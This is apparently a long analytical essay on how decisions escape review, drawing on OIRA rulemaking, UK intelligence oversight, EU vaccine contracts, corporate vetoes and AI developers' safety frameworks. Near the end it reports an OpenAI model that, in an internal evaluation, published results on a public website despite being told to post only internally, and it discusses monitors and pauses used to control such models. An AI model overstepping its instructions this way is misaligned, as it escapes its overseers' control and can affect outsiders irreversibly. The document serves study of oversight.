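US policy encourages agencies to adopt technical standards from private bodies, such as the American Society for Testing and Materials, instead of writing their own. This saves work, and companies may already meet the standard. It may also lead to lighter review, because OIRA has less reason to reopen a text that many parties have already agreed on. Mendelson searched federal regulations, where thousands of rules used such standards, and found only eighteen cases in which an agency had modified the standard it adopted.

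The number is suggestive, but agencies may simply be choosing standards they already like. The concern for an overseer is that a private committee, on which it had no seat, made the real decisions months or years earlier. By the time the standard arrives, changing one clause may mean giving up the whole standard.

An agency can also leave a matter to the states. The EPA can grant California a waiver to set its own vehicle-emission standards, and OIRA doesn't treat the waiver as a rule. The Food and Drug Administration has not fully used its power to set standards for bottled water, in part because the states have acted. The agency gives up control over the result, so this route suits officials who would prefer to do nothing but is a poor choice for those with strong views about the details.

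Inaction is particularly hard to detect because there is no document to review, and the people it harms may be too scattered to complain. Someone who drinks bottled water, for example, is unlikely to write to OIRA about a rule that an agency never proposed. As head of OIRA, Graham partly addressed this by writing to agencies to suggest rules, such as trans fat labels on food, and by inviting the public to send him ideas. A safety committee could ask management once a year which precautions it had considered and rejected.

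### Obscuring or timing the submission

Some tactics let a matter reach the reviewer but make it hard to review effectively. An agency might send OIRA a dozen rules in one week, combine several into one very large package, or submit a rule a few days before a court-ordered deadline. It might write an analysis that is difficult to follow, or compare its preferred option only with alternatives that nobody would choose. These submissions can meet every formal requirement and still avoid meaningful review.

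Timing is the most effective of these routes when a statute or a court has set the deadline. A late OIRA review does not excuse the agency from missing that deadline, so OIRA is under pressure to finish in time. In other cases OIRA can take longer, and it often exceeds its ordinary limit of 90 days. It can also hold back the agency's other rules until the agency starts submitting urgent ones earlier.

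Poor analysis may backfire, because OIRA may take a confusing calculation as a sign that the agency did the work badly and look more closely. Mendelson and Wiener suggest that OIRA could lower unclear benefit estimates and raise unclear cost estimates until the agency provides better ones. This is useful for any committee with less expertise than the people it oversees, since it gives those people a reason to explain their work. The adjustment has to be predictable, though, or they will spend their time guessing what the committee wants instead of improving their estimates.

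Their list also includes building a coalition. An agency may gather support from other departments, campaign groups and friendly companies before the review begins, so that the rule is politically hard to change. Much of this is ordinary consultation, and rulemaking is supposed to be public. It becomes a concern when the agency makes promises to its allies that it can't keep if the reviewer objects.

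### Leaving the remit altogether

For decades, OIRA did not review the rules of "independent" agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress had given some protection from presidential control. An existing agency could rarely choose to become independent, but Congress could move work from an agency that OIRA reviewed to one that it didn't. This reduced what OIRA reviewed, whether or not anyone intended to weaken it. For example, when Congress set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis, it listed the bureau as an independent agency and gave it functions from the housing department and the Treasury, among others.

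In 2011, President Obama asked independent agencies to follow the same principles of analysis as other agencies, but did not require them to submit their rules to OIRA. President Trump's Executive Order 14215, of February 2025, brought them under OIRA review, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Moving a function to an independent agency therefore no longer exempts it from OIRA review. But a later president could undo this order as easily as Obama undid Bush's order on guidance.

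Britain has a longer-running dispute about intelligence work moving outside an oversight committee's remit. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) is made up of members of both Houses, who can see secret material. The Justice and Security Act 2013 names MI5, MI6 and GCHQ as agencies the ISC can oversee. The committee can examine other intelligence and security work in government only if it is covered by a memorandum of understanding between the committee and the Prime Minister. The memorandum covered parts of the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office. While the Act was going through Parliament, the government gave an assurance that this arrangement would let the ISC oversee substantively all of central government's intelligence and security activity, including in the future.

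Other departments then took on security work. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gave ministers power to block company takeovers that threatened national security, and a new unit in the business department handled the cases. The memorandum did not mention the unit. The House of Lords voted to give the ISC a role in overseeing it, but the government had the House of Commons reverse the change. Ministers argued that the Commons committee for the business department could oversee the unit.

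The ISC objected that an ordinary departmental committee could not routinely see the highly classified material behind such decisions. In its annual reports, it complained that security work was spreading to policy departments outside the memorandum, and it asked the government to update the memorandum. Ministers maintained that each department already had its own committee. The two sides had still not agreed on a revision at the end of 2023. They can amend the memorandum at any time by agreement, so it may have changed since.

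The government's position has some merit. Screening takeovers is partly economic policy, and a committee that follows the business department all year will understand that part better. But Parliament created the ISC because ordinary committees can't examine secrets, and no committee can properly check a decision without seeing the evidence for it. There is no good evidence that ministers placed the work in other departments to escape the ISC, though they knowingly chose to keep the gap when they rejected the Lords' change.

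The ISC had difficulty because the memorandum setting out its remit listed units by name. Any reorganisation could make the list out of date, and the committee could not correct it without the consent of the Prime Minister whose government it was overseeing. An overseer in this position can watch for new units, job advertisements and budget lines that describe its kind of work under another department's name. A more lasting solution is to define the remit by function, so that it still covers the work if another unit takes it over.

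### Which routes to watch most closely

Mendelson and Wiener treat avoidance as a repeated game, because agencies and OIRA have to keep dealing with each other, and they use this approach to work out which routes deserve most attention. They begin with a model by Emerson Tiller and Pablo Spiller, in which an agency chooses the instrument that leaves it best off. If a court could easily overturn a rule but would find a long series of individual cases laborious to review, the agency may decide individual cases instead, even if it would otherwise have preferred a rule.

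Mendelson and Wiener add that once OIRA notices an agency has avoided its review, it can demand more information with every later submission or require a list of all planned guidance. It can also reward cooperative agencies by reviewing their rules faster. An agency that expects these responses may decide that avoidance isn't worth the trouble.

In a simple version of the argument, avoiding review benefits an agency only if the immediate gain is larger than the chance of being noticed multiplied by the loss from the reviewer's response. Suppose skipping a review saves an agency ten weeks, but OIRA's response, if it noticed, would make the agency lose thirty weeks over the next few years. If OIRA has an 80% chance of noticing, the expected loss is 24 weeks and the agency should submit the rule. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is six weeks and the agency gains by avoiding review.

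Splitting and guidance are therefore probably less of a threat than their fame suggests. Both leave public documents, and the companies affected have an incentive to complain to OIRA. Public announcements are visible too. In 1993 *The Washington Post* reported new labelling requirements for meat and poultry that OIRA had never received. The head of OIRA called the agency and insisted that it submit or withdraw the rule, and the agency submitted it. Settlements and enforcement cases are more worrying, because OIRA sees fewer of them and has less freedom to respond. Mendelson and Wiener call these rankings conjectures, and nobody has yet tested them properly.

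The argument also depends on conditions that many oversight bodies don't meet. First, the reviewer must be able to make the next round harder. OpenAI and Microsoft dealt with each other constantly, but that apparently didn't prevent Microsoft's test in India, perhaps because OpenAI had so little leverage. Second, the decision-makers must expect to be there for the next round. A career official may work with the same reviewers for twenty years, while a political appointee or an executive about to change jobs has much less to lose. Third, the reviewer must be willing to respond. Nou notes that a president may offer an agency lighter review as part of a bargain over something else.

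Closing one route can push decisions into another. Connor Raso has argued that closer review of guidance could lead agencies to rely more on individual cases, and Stuart Shapiro has compared the problem to Whac-a-Mole. Lowering the threshold for review can also weaken scrutiny of important rules. If OIRA reviews many more small rules with the same staff, it has less time for each large one, and an agency may get an important rule through more easily.

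A committee that closes a visible route should work out beforehand where decisions are likely to go next, and look there. A quick, light review of an instrument the committee can see is sometimes better than a heavy one that drives people towards instruments it can't. For example, a safety committee that clears small product trials in two days will probably hear about most of them. If clearance takes two months, people will relabel some trials as "customer support" to avoid review.

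## Checking contracts and side agreements

A contract can leave a committee with nothing to decide, even if the committee meets on schedule and reads every paper it receives. The negotiators may have fixed the terms before the committee met, or the contract may give an outsider a veto over the committee's decisions. A company can also replace one joint negotiation with many separate deals, none of which looks important enough to review.

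### Terms fixed before the committee meets

In June 2020 the EU's member states agreed to buy COVID-19 vaccines jointly through the European Commission, the EU's executive. By November 2021 the Commission had signed 11 contracts with eight manufacturers, worth about €71 billion. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), the member states took part through two bodies. A steering board, with one representative from each country, oversaw the negotiations and validated each contract before the Commission signed it. A joint negotiation team of Commission officials and representatives of seven countries negotiated with the manufacturers.

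A purchase normally had three stages. The Commission first studied the market by sending questionnaires to manufacturers and meeting some of them. Once the steering board approved talks with a company, the joint team held preliminary negotiations on price, volume, liability for side effects, delivery and payment, and recorded the result in a non-binding "term sheet". If the board was satisfied, the Commission invited the company to submit a formal tender, and a final round of negotiation led to the signed contract.

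The auditors found that for the first nine contracts, the tender added nothing on the major points to what the two sides had already agreed informally, although it was officially a chance to improve the terms. Companies had only ten days to respond to the invitation. The real bargaining took place in the preliminary negotiations, so anyone absent from them had little influence on the result.

In March 2021 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen conducted the preliminary negotiations with Pfizer and its partner BioNTech herself. This was the only contract for which the joint team took no part in them, and leaving the team out went against the Commission's own decision on how to buy vaccines. In mid-March the steering board agreed to plan a meeting with scientific advisers about the vaccine strategy for 2022, but the meeting never happened.

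On 9 April the Commission presented the negotiated conditions to the steering board, which agreed to launch the tender. The parties signed the contract on 19 May. It was for 900 million doses, to be delivered in 2022 and 2023, with an option on another 900 million. It was the largest of the 11 contracts and, with the option, covered nearly two-fifths of all the doses.

The auditors asked the Commission which scientists it had consulted, when the talks took place, what records it had kept and what terms it had agreed. They received nothing, although they had access to the relevant documents on the other negotiations.

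The Commission told the auditors that it relied on Pfizer/BioNTech because the company could supply the EU reliably. Reliability was a serious consideration in the spring of 2021 because AstraZeneca had delivered only 30 million of the 120 million doses agreed for the first quarter, and extra deliveries from Pfizer/BioNTech helped make up the shortfall. A defender of von der Leyen could add that a president may get more out of a chief executive than a team of officials can, and that the steering board saw the terms while they were still non-binding.

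These are good arguments for the choice of supplier, but they don't explain why the joint team was absent. The shortage that spring is a weak reason for skipping a step, because the doses were for the following two years. The contract therefore bypassed the joint team, though the steering board did approve the tender before anyone signed. The board's review came too late if it could no longer change the price or the quantity on 9 April, and the auditors do not report that it tried. There is also no evidence that von der Leyen took over the talks to avoid scrutiny.

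The Commission also refused to release text messages between von der Leyen and Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla. In January 2022 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in the Commission's handling of one request. *The New York Times* challenged a separate refusal in the EU's General Court, which annulled it in May 2025. The Commission had said it did not have the messages, and the court ruled that it had not credibly explained why. The case was about access to documents, so the court did not decide whether the contract was good or whether von der Leyen should have negotiated it.

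A reviewer can compare the date when the parties settled the price and quantity with the date when the committee first saw them. Term sheets, letters of intent and emails headed "agreed in principle" help to establish when the terms were settled. If the committee saw them only afterward, the reviewer should ask what would happen if the committee tried to change one major term now. If the other side would walk away, the committee can accept or reject the deal but can no longer shape it.

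### Giving an outsider a veto

Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI reportedly included a veto over one of OpenAI's best-known safety commitments. In its charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with and start helping any rival that came close to safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.

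Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI, made this "merge and assist" clause his main safety demand during the negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft had gained the power to veto any such merger. The technology newsletter Tech Brew gave this account in its summary of the *New Yorker* investigation of Altman, which drew on Amodei's own notes. Because Amodei now runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, there is reason to see the contract itself before treating the matter as settled.

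If the account is right, the wording of the pledge stayed the same, but the power to carry out part of it passed to Microsoft. A new director who read only the charter would have believed that OpenAI could merge with a safer rival whenever the pledge called for it.

The veto may have left some of the pledge intact. Tech Brew describes a veto over a merger, so OpenAI might still have been able to stop competing, or to lend a rival its researchers, without merging. Microsoft also had an ordinary commercial reason to want the veto, since an investor doesn't want a company it has funded to give its assets to a competitor. Even if nobody intended to weaken a safety commitment, the veto conflicted with the pledge, and a contract reviewer should have told the directors about the conflict before they signed.

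A Delaware lawsuit about the investment bank Moelis & Company deals with much broader vetoes. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and section 141(a) of its corporation law puts a company's business under the direction of its board, unless that law or the company's charter provides otherwise. In April 2014, the day before its shares began trading, Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, and three entities he controlled.

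The Delaware Court of Chancery's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024) describes the rights that a stockholder agreement gave the company's founder, Ken Moelis. The board needed his advance written consent for eighteen categories of action, which covered almost everything it could do. He could name candidates for a majority of the board's seats, even after he no longer held a majority of the votes. Every committee also had to include his nominees in the same proportion as the full board. If six of eleven directors were his nominees, a five-member committee would have needed about three of them. The directors therefore needed his agreement to set up an independent committee that included none of his nominees.

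A pension fund that owned shares in the company sued. The company replied that every contract limits a board. A company that agrees to buy only from one supplier can't buy from another, and a loan agreement may penalise it for paying a dividend, yet nobody thinks these contracts are illegal. It argued that a court had no principled way to strike down one contract and keep the others.

Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster, the judge, thought courts could tell the difference by comparing a disputed contract with clear examples of each kind. The only parties to this agreement were the company, its founder and his entities. Most of the disputed terms bound the board itself, they were not tied to a commercial deal, and the board could not terminate the agreement. Laster concluded that the agreement was an arrangement for governing the company. He struck down the eighteen consent rights taken together,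 the rule on committees and three of the six rules on the board's composition. The other three survived because they helped the founder put candidates forward without dictating how the directors should judge them.

The company had also argued that Moelis could only block decisions, so the board still made them. Laster answered that Moelis had so many vetoes that the directors were like managers who propose options for somebody else to approve. This was especially true because Moelis was also chief executive and chairman, so he had the information that, in Aghion and Tirole's model, turns a formal right to decide into real control.

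According to *Stockholders Agreements* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, Laster's decision prompted Delaware's legislature to change the law. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code now lets a company make such contracts with current or prospective stockholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The provision took effect on 1 August 2024, less than six months after the decision, according to Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*. Under it, a company may promise not to take certain actions, or to take them only with another person's consent. It may also promise that particular people or bodies, which could include its own board, will act in a certain way.

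The Delaware General Assembly's new law, *DE SB313*, makes a term in a stockholder agreement unenforceable against the company to the extent that it contradicts the company's charter, or would break Delaware law if the charter contained it. An oversight committee whose powers are in the charter therefore has some protection against a later stockholder agreement, but a committee that exists only because of a board resolution does not get that protection from this provision.

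In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision without ruling on whether the vetoes had been lawful under the old law. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that the court held the pension fund had sued too late. The company could lawfully have put the disputed terms in its charter, so they were "voidable" (open to challenge, but subject to defences such as delay) rather than void from the start. The fund had waited nine years after the company disclosed the agreement, without a good explanation.

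The fund argued that the agreement was a continuing wrong, which would have kept its claim alive. The court disagreed because the company had signed at one particular time, and what followed was only the effect of signing. Lawyers differ on whether the new statute, which did not decide this case, applies to older contracts. Hoggatt and colleagues write that it expressly does not apply retroactively, while Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* states that it does, except in lawsuits that had finished or were pending when it took effect.

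A committee that discovers a veto should object promptly, since a court may treat years of silence as a reason to leave the veto in place. A court might be more lenient about a delay if the agreement was undisclosed, because the delay would be easier to explain. But a committee should not expect the law to solve the problem, because even a lawful veto can leave the committee with nothing to decide.

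### Replacing one negotiation with many separate deals

In February 2015 Kostal UK, which makes electrical parts for cars, signed an agreement giving the trade union Unite the sole right to negotiate for the company's manual workers. The agreement set out a four-stage procedure for disputes and barred either side from making changes until the procedure was complete. It was binding "in honour" only, so neither side could enforce it in court as a contract.

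The UK Supreme Court's *Kostal UK Ltd (Respondent) v Dunkley and others (Appellants)* (2021) describes the first pay talks. In November 2015 Kostal offered a 2% rise, a further 2% for lower earners and a Christmas bonus worth 2% of basic pay. In return it wanted less sick pay for new starters, a lower Sunday overtime rate and a change to breaks. Four-fifths of the union's members at the company voted, and 78.4% of those who voted rejected the offer.

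A week after the ballot, with the procedure still under way, Kostal made each employee the same offer by letter. Anyone who did not accept within eight days would lose the bonus. By January, according to the company, 91% had accepted. Kostal then made a similar offer to the rest and warned them that it might give notice to end their contracts if they could not agree. When the company and the union reached a collective agreement in November 2016, over 97% of employees had already accepted individual offers, and the agreement gave them largely what Kostal had proposed a year earlier.

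Kostal had told the union that it was writing to employees directly because it would otherwise run out of time to pay the bonus before Christmas, and had insisted that it could not pay the bonus later. Yet its January offer included an equivalent amount. A reviewer should be wary of a deadline set by the people who want to skip a step, and should check afterwards whether it was real.

Under British law, an employer may not make offers to union members if the offers would have a "prohibited result" and the employer's sole or main purpose is to achieve it. The prohibited result is that collective agreement will not, or will no longer, determine one or more of the workers' terms of employment. The employer must show what its purpose was.

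Kostal argued that the law covered only offers that required workers to give up collective bargaining. The workers argued that it covered any direct offer to change a term without the union's agreement. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, rejected both readings. Kostal's reading would have let managers send out individual offers before meeting the union, then see how many people accepted before deciding whether to negotiate. The workers' reading would have come close to giving the union a veto over every change, because the employer would have risked a penalty for any direct offer it made after talks had failed.

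In applying its test, the court assumes that every worker accepts the employer's offer, and considers whether collective agreement would then fail to determine one or more of their terms. There must have been a real possibility that a collective agreement would have determined those terms without the offers. Courts should ordinarily assume that this possibility existed if the employer agreed a bargaining procedure but didn't follow it. Once the employer has exhausted the procedure, it may approach workers directly. The workers don't have to prove that the union would have won them a better deal.

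Kostal could have reached that point lawfully. Under its agreement with Unite, it only had to complete the third-stage meeting and then decline to refer the dispute to ACAS, the British conciliation service. Instead it agreed to conciliation and made its second round of offers while the procedure was still running. The employment tribunal that first heard the case found that Kostal had consciously decided to bypass further meaningful negotiation.

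All five judges found against Kostal, but two preferred a different test. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lady Arden and Lord Burrows did not think exhausting the procedure would always protect an employer, for instance one that had been determined to thwart the negotiations from the start. They would have required the employer to show it made the offers for a genuine business purpose. Their test is better at catching a manager who follows the procedure with no intention of reaching agreement, but the majority's is easier to apply because people can usually establish whether a procedure has finished without arguing about motives.

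The Supreme Court restored the tribunal's awards of £3,800 for each unlawful offer. The 111 awards totalled £421,800 and went to 57 workers, most of whom had received both offers. The amount did not depend on what a worker had lost. Each award was more than nine times the disputed bonus for someone earning £20,000, which was £400. A fixed penalty for each offer makes this route more expensive as the number of separate deals grows.

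Unlike an oversight body, a union negotiates for its members and has no general duty to review the employer's decisions. An employer that has finished negotiating may go ahead without the union's consent, whereas a company that needs its committee's approval must wait for it. But any reviewer facing many small contracts can still usefully assume, as the court did, that everyone accepts.

Suppose an AI developer's safety committee is drafting standard conditions for customers who get early access to a model. Meanwhile, the sales department signs 40 access agreements, each covering 50 people. No single agreement seems to need the committee's attention, but together they give 2,000 people access on terms the committee never saw. By the time the conditions are ready, they may apply to hardly anyone. The reviewer should therefore read a sample of the agreements and ask what the committee would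 still have to decide if all 40 took effect.

### What a contract reviewer should look for

A reviewer should ask for every document, including annexes, side letters and any earlier agreement that the contract mentions, because the clause that limits the committee may be in a document with an unremarkable title. The table lists the clauses to check most carefully.

| Clause | What to look for | What to ask before signing |
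|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | "Prior written consent"; a right to block a merger, a delay or a withdrawal | Which of the committee's decisions could the other party stop? |
| Exclusivity | A promise to deal with one partner only, or to serve it first | Could the company still pause or restrict what it has promised? |
| Confidentiality towards the committee | Limits on who may see the contract, test results or incident reports | Can committee members and their advisers see everything they need? |
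| Automatic renewal | A notice period that ends before the committee meets; options on fixed terms | Who decides whether to renew, and by what date? |
| Terms that override company policy | "This agreement prevails" over other documents | Which policies or charter provisions does it contradict? |
| Exit costs | Advance payments, minimum purchases, termination fees | What would it cost to leave now, and in six months? |

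Reviewers should read vetoes together as well as individually. Laster ruled on the combined effect of Moelis's eighteen consent rights and left open whether a smaller set would have been lawful. A clause can work like a veto whatever it is called. For example, a right to be "consulted" has that effect if the company can't proceed until the other party replies and the reply has no deadline.

Exclusivity clauses can limit a committee without mentioning it. If a developer promises to deliver every new model to a partner within 30 days of finishing it, a committee that needs 60 days for its review must either rush or put the company in breach. Promises to other customers matter too. Britain negotiated priority access in four of its five vaccine contracts, while none of the EU's eight advance purchase contracts explicitly gave it priority if demand exceeded supply. In June 2021 a Brussels court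 found that AstraZeneca had intentionally breached its EU contract by not using two of its factories to supply the EU, and so giving priority to Britain.

Companies often have good reasons for confidentiality. The Commission told the auditors that the steering board's minutes left out parts of its discussions partly to avoid leaks during the vaccine negotiations. But a clause that lets only "employees who need to know" see a contract could exclude an outside committee member, even if nobody intended that. The simplest remedy is to name the committee and its advisers among those allowed to see the documents. A promise of "appropriate information" lets management decide what the committee sees.

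A contract with automatic renewal continues unless the company gives notice in time. If a three-year contract ends on 31 December and requires 90 days' notice, the company must cancel by 2 October. A committee that meets in mid-October will be too late to stop the contract renewing for another three years. The reviewer should put the notice date on the committee's calendar when the company signs, and schedule the discussion at least one meeting before that date. Options need the same care, because they let someone enlarge a deal later on terms the committee may have considered only briefly. In the vaccine programme, the steering board had to express interest in extra doses and instruct the joint team to negotiate the conditions before the Commission could take up an option.

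A clause that puts the contract above company policy is common and usually harmless, since it prevents arguments about which document applies. It becomes a problem if one of the policies gives the committee its powers. A safety policy might allow the committee to suspend a model at any time, while a customer contract promises uninterrupted service for two years. If the committee ordered a suspension, the company would have to break either the policy or the contract, and the customer is more likely than the committee to sue. The reviewer should ask for an exception in the contract for suspensions that the committee orders.

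Exit costs determine whether a committee can still change its mind. By the end of 2021 the Commission had paid vaccine manufacturers more than €2.55 billion in advance, and it risked losing some of that money if a vaccine wasn't authorised. That may have been a sensible price for getting vaccines early, but a committee should know how much money is at risk before it approves such a deal. It should also check that the company can use its right to leave. Three of the vaccine contracts didn't specify when a manufacturer had to deliver the minimum number of doses, so it was unclear when the Commission could terminate them for non-delivery. The right to leave is also worth little if the partner keeps a working copy of the model, such as the one Microsoft evidently had for its test in India.

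## Checking what triggers a review at an AI developer

An AI developer's contracts can limit what its reviewers may still decide, but its safety framework determines whether anyone has to consult the reviewers. A safety framework is a policy that describes the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March. On 10 March it lets 300 of its researchers use the model to write code. A partner company gets access on 1 April, a few thousand customers join a limited preview on 1 May, and the public can use the model from 1 June. Any of these events could trigger a review, and the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat them differently.

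### What the frameworks require at each step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger. Staff report their test results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The SAG makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides.

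Anthropic relies more on published reports. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and separate analyses of some models in between. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether development and deployment go ahead.

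Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind reviews a "safety case", a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable, before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level. The September 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach such a level in AI research.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
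| Training | Safeguards during development if the model reaches Critical | The scaling officer approves "relevant" development decisions | Regular tests for early signs of a critical capability |
| Internal use | Tests and a report to the SAG if the model is an agent that substantially advances the frontier | Published analysis within 30 days of finding that its risks significantly exceed those already analysed | Safety case before large-scale use, if the model is at a critical level for AI research |
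| Partner access | As for public release, if the access counts as external deployment | The scaling officer reviews major contracts | As for public release, if the access counts as a launch |
| Limited preview | As for public release | As for public release, if the preview counts as public | As for public release, if the preview counts as a launch |
| Public release | Tests and a report to the SAG; a High model also needs adequate safeguards | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Safety case, if the model is at a critical level |
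| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and scaling officer | Internal governance councils |

Each company judges for itself whether its model has reached the level that triggers the stricter steps. OpenAI's framework gives the SAG the final word when it is unclear whether a model is covered, which is more than Microsoft published about the DSB. However, the SAG can only rule on a case if somebody refers it. The framework also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but a team that expects no increase has little reason to run the tests that would reveal one.

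OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. It can also make decisions without the SAG's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by never finishing its review. This is a reasonable worry, but OIRA's 90-day limit deals with the same problem without letting an agency skip the review. If OpenAI's leadership made a decision this way, it would comply with the framework but still bypass the SAG. The board's Safety and Security Committee could reverse the decision afterwards.

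At Anthropic, the same person, the scaling officer, makes the "judgment calls" about what the policy means and approves decisions under it. The duty to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, is useful because it could catch a partner agreement that the sales department didn't consider a release.

### Internal use before any release

If the developer in the example began its review on 15 May, two weeks before the public release, its researchers would already have been using the model for 66 days. Reviewers could still delay the release, but they could not undo anything the model had done inside the company. Some of the next model's code might already depend on the current model's work.

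A review triggered only by release would never happen for a model that is never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). This is normal research. Anthropic discussed Model 2 in its Risk Report only because its policy has a trigger other than release.

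In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and argued that governance of this use appeared to be absent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published the same month, partly addresses this concern, since it covers "significant agents deployed only internally". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new text, welcomed its attention to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) during internal deployment, but found the proposed safeguards inadequate.

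The framework's triggers for internal use are also narrow. It requires safeguards against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment" only for models with High capability in cybersecurity, and it gives no number for "large-scale". A model reaches High in AI self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI would surely use such a model heavily internally, yet at that level the table of requirements adds only security controls.

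OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored internal use. Staff then saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. It built new evaluations based on that behaviour, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. After testing these changes, OpenAI restored limited access, several weeks before it published the account.

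In one internal evaluation, the model published its results on a public website although it was told to post them only on OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several outsiders had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The result was harmless, but the incident shows that internal use of a model can affect outsiders before any release, and that stopping the model may not reverse the effect.

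OpenAI argues that limited deployment is valuable because no fixed set of tests will predict everything a model does. The argument is strong, and the company caught the problem because it had kept the deployment small and watched it. But the argument only works if someone has decided in advance how many people may use the model, who watches it and who can stop it. OpenAI's account uses "we" for every decision, without naming any person or committee that approved the first internal use, ordered the pause or restored access. It also gives no exact dates for these decisions.

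The framework probably covered the model as a significant internal agent, and the reference to existing evaluations suggests that some review took place. On this evidence, the failure was a gap in the tests, and nothing published shows that anyone bypassed the SAG. An auditor could check whether anyone did by comparing the date the first employee got access to the model with the date of the SAG's recommendation.

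A different weakness of Anthropic's rule for internal models is that the 30 days start only when the company determines that a model could pose risks significantly beyond those it has already analysed in public. The rule covers risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings and from automated research. In the example, if staff started using the model on 10 March and the company made this determination on 20 April, the analysis would be due on 20 May, 71 days after internal use began. A determination in June would move the deadline to July.

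The policy requires the next Risk Report to discuss how Anthropic decided to deploy such models internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This will help outsiders judge the company's record, but only long after the deployment has taken effect. Publication also doesn't guarantee that the analysis is sound. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, but METR had no power to make Anthropic wait for a better argument.

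### Partners, contractors and previews

Partner access is easy to miss because it is neither internal use nor public release. Microsoft's test in India is one example. Anthropic faced a smaller dispute about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026. Its policy at the time required a published discussion when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. gentic.news argued that outside customers had received the model weeks before Anthropic published that discussion. It quoted an Anthropic document, according to which the model went first to Anthropic's staff and then to "a small set of external customers" in a research programme.

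gentic.news is a minor outlet, and the exact dates are uncertain. Even if it is right about them, a programme for a few chosen customers isn't public in the ordinary sense of the word, so Anthropic probably kept to its rule. The 30-day rule for internal models might have covered the interval, but that depends on when Anthropic determined that the model met its conditions. This looks like a gap in the policy. If the purpose of the analysis is to inform people about a model's risks before outsiders can use it, the wording should mention outsiders instead of the public. The July 2026 version still refers to models that Anthropic publicly deploys.

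The same gap can exist for contractors. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers, automatic filters that check a model's traffic to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access without the filters and generated around 133 million exchanges. The figures come from Anthropic's Risk Report.

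A committee that approved a model because its filters worked would want to know that a channel with 50,000 people ran without them. This holds even though people paid to rate answers are less worrying than anonymous customers, and there is no evidence that anyone chose these platforms to avoid the filters. Asking the company for a list of everyone who can use a model, and through which channel, is better than asking whether it has released the model.

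### Disputes over labels

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the report on a model's safety testing that usually accompanies a release. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card. OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 did not surpass its o3 model in intelligence.

The Preparedness Framework covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, but it doesn't define the term. OpenAI announced the framework the day after it released GPT-4.1, and promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". Its examples of past releases where it had done this included o3-mini, a small model, and deep research, a product built on another model. If these counted as frontier releases, it is hard to see why GPT-4.1 did not.

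OpenAI's position is still defensible. If a new model is weaker than one the company has already tested, readers may learn little from a full report on it. Under the framework, a model derived from one below the High threshold will also ordinarily need no further safeguards. But the argument depends on a comparison of the two models, and outsiders would expect to find that comparison in a system card.

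The missing document was a public report, so its absence doesn't establish that OpenAI skipped its internal review. The SAG may have examined GPT-4.1, or decided that the framework did not cover it. Either should have left a record, because OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Without that record, the case is best described as a gap in the duty to publish, which an undefined word made possible. If no one asked the SAG, the release probably also bypassed internal review.

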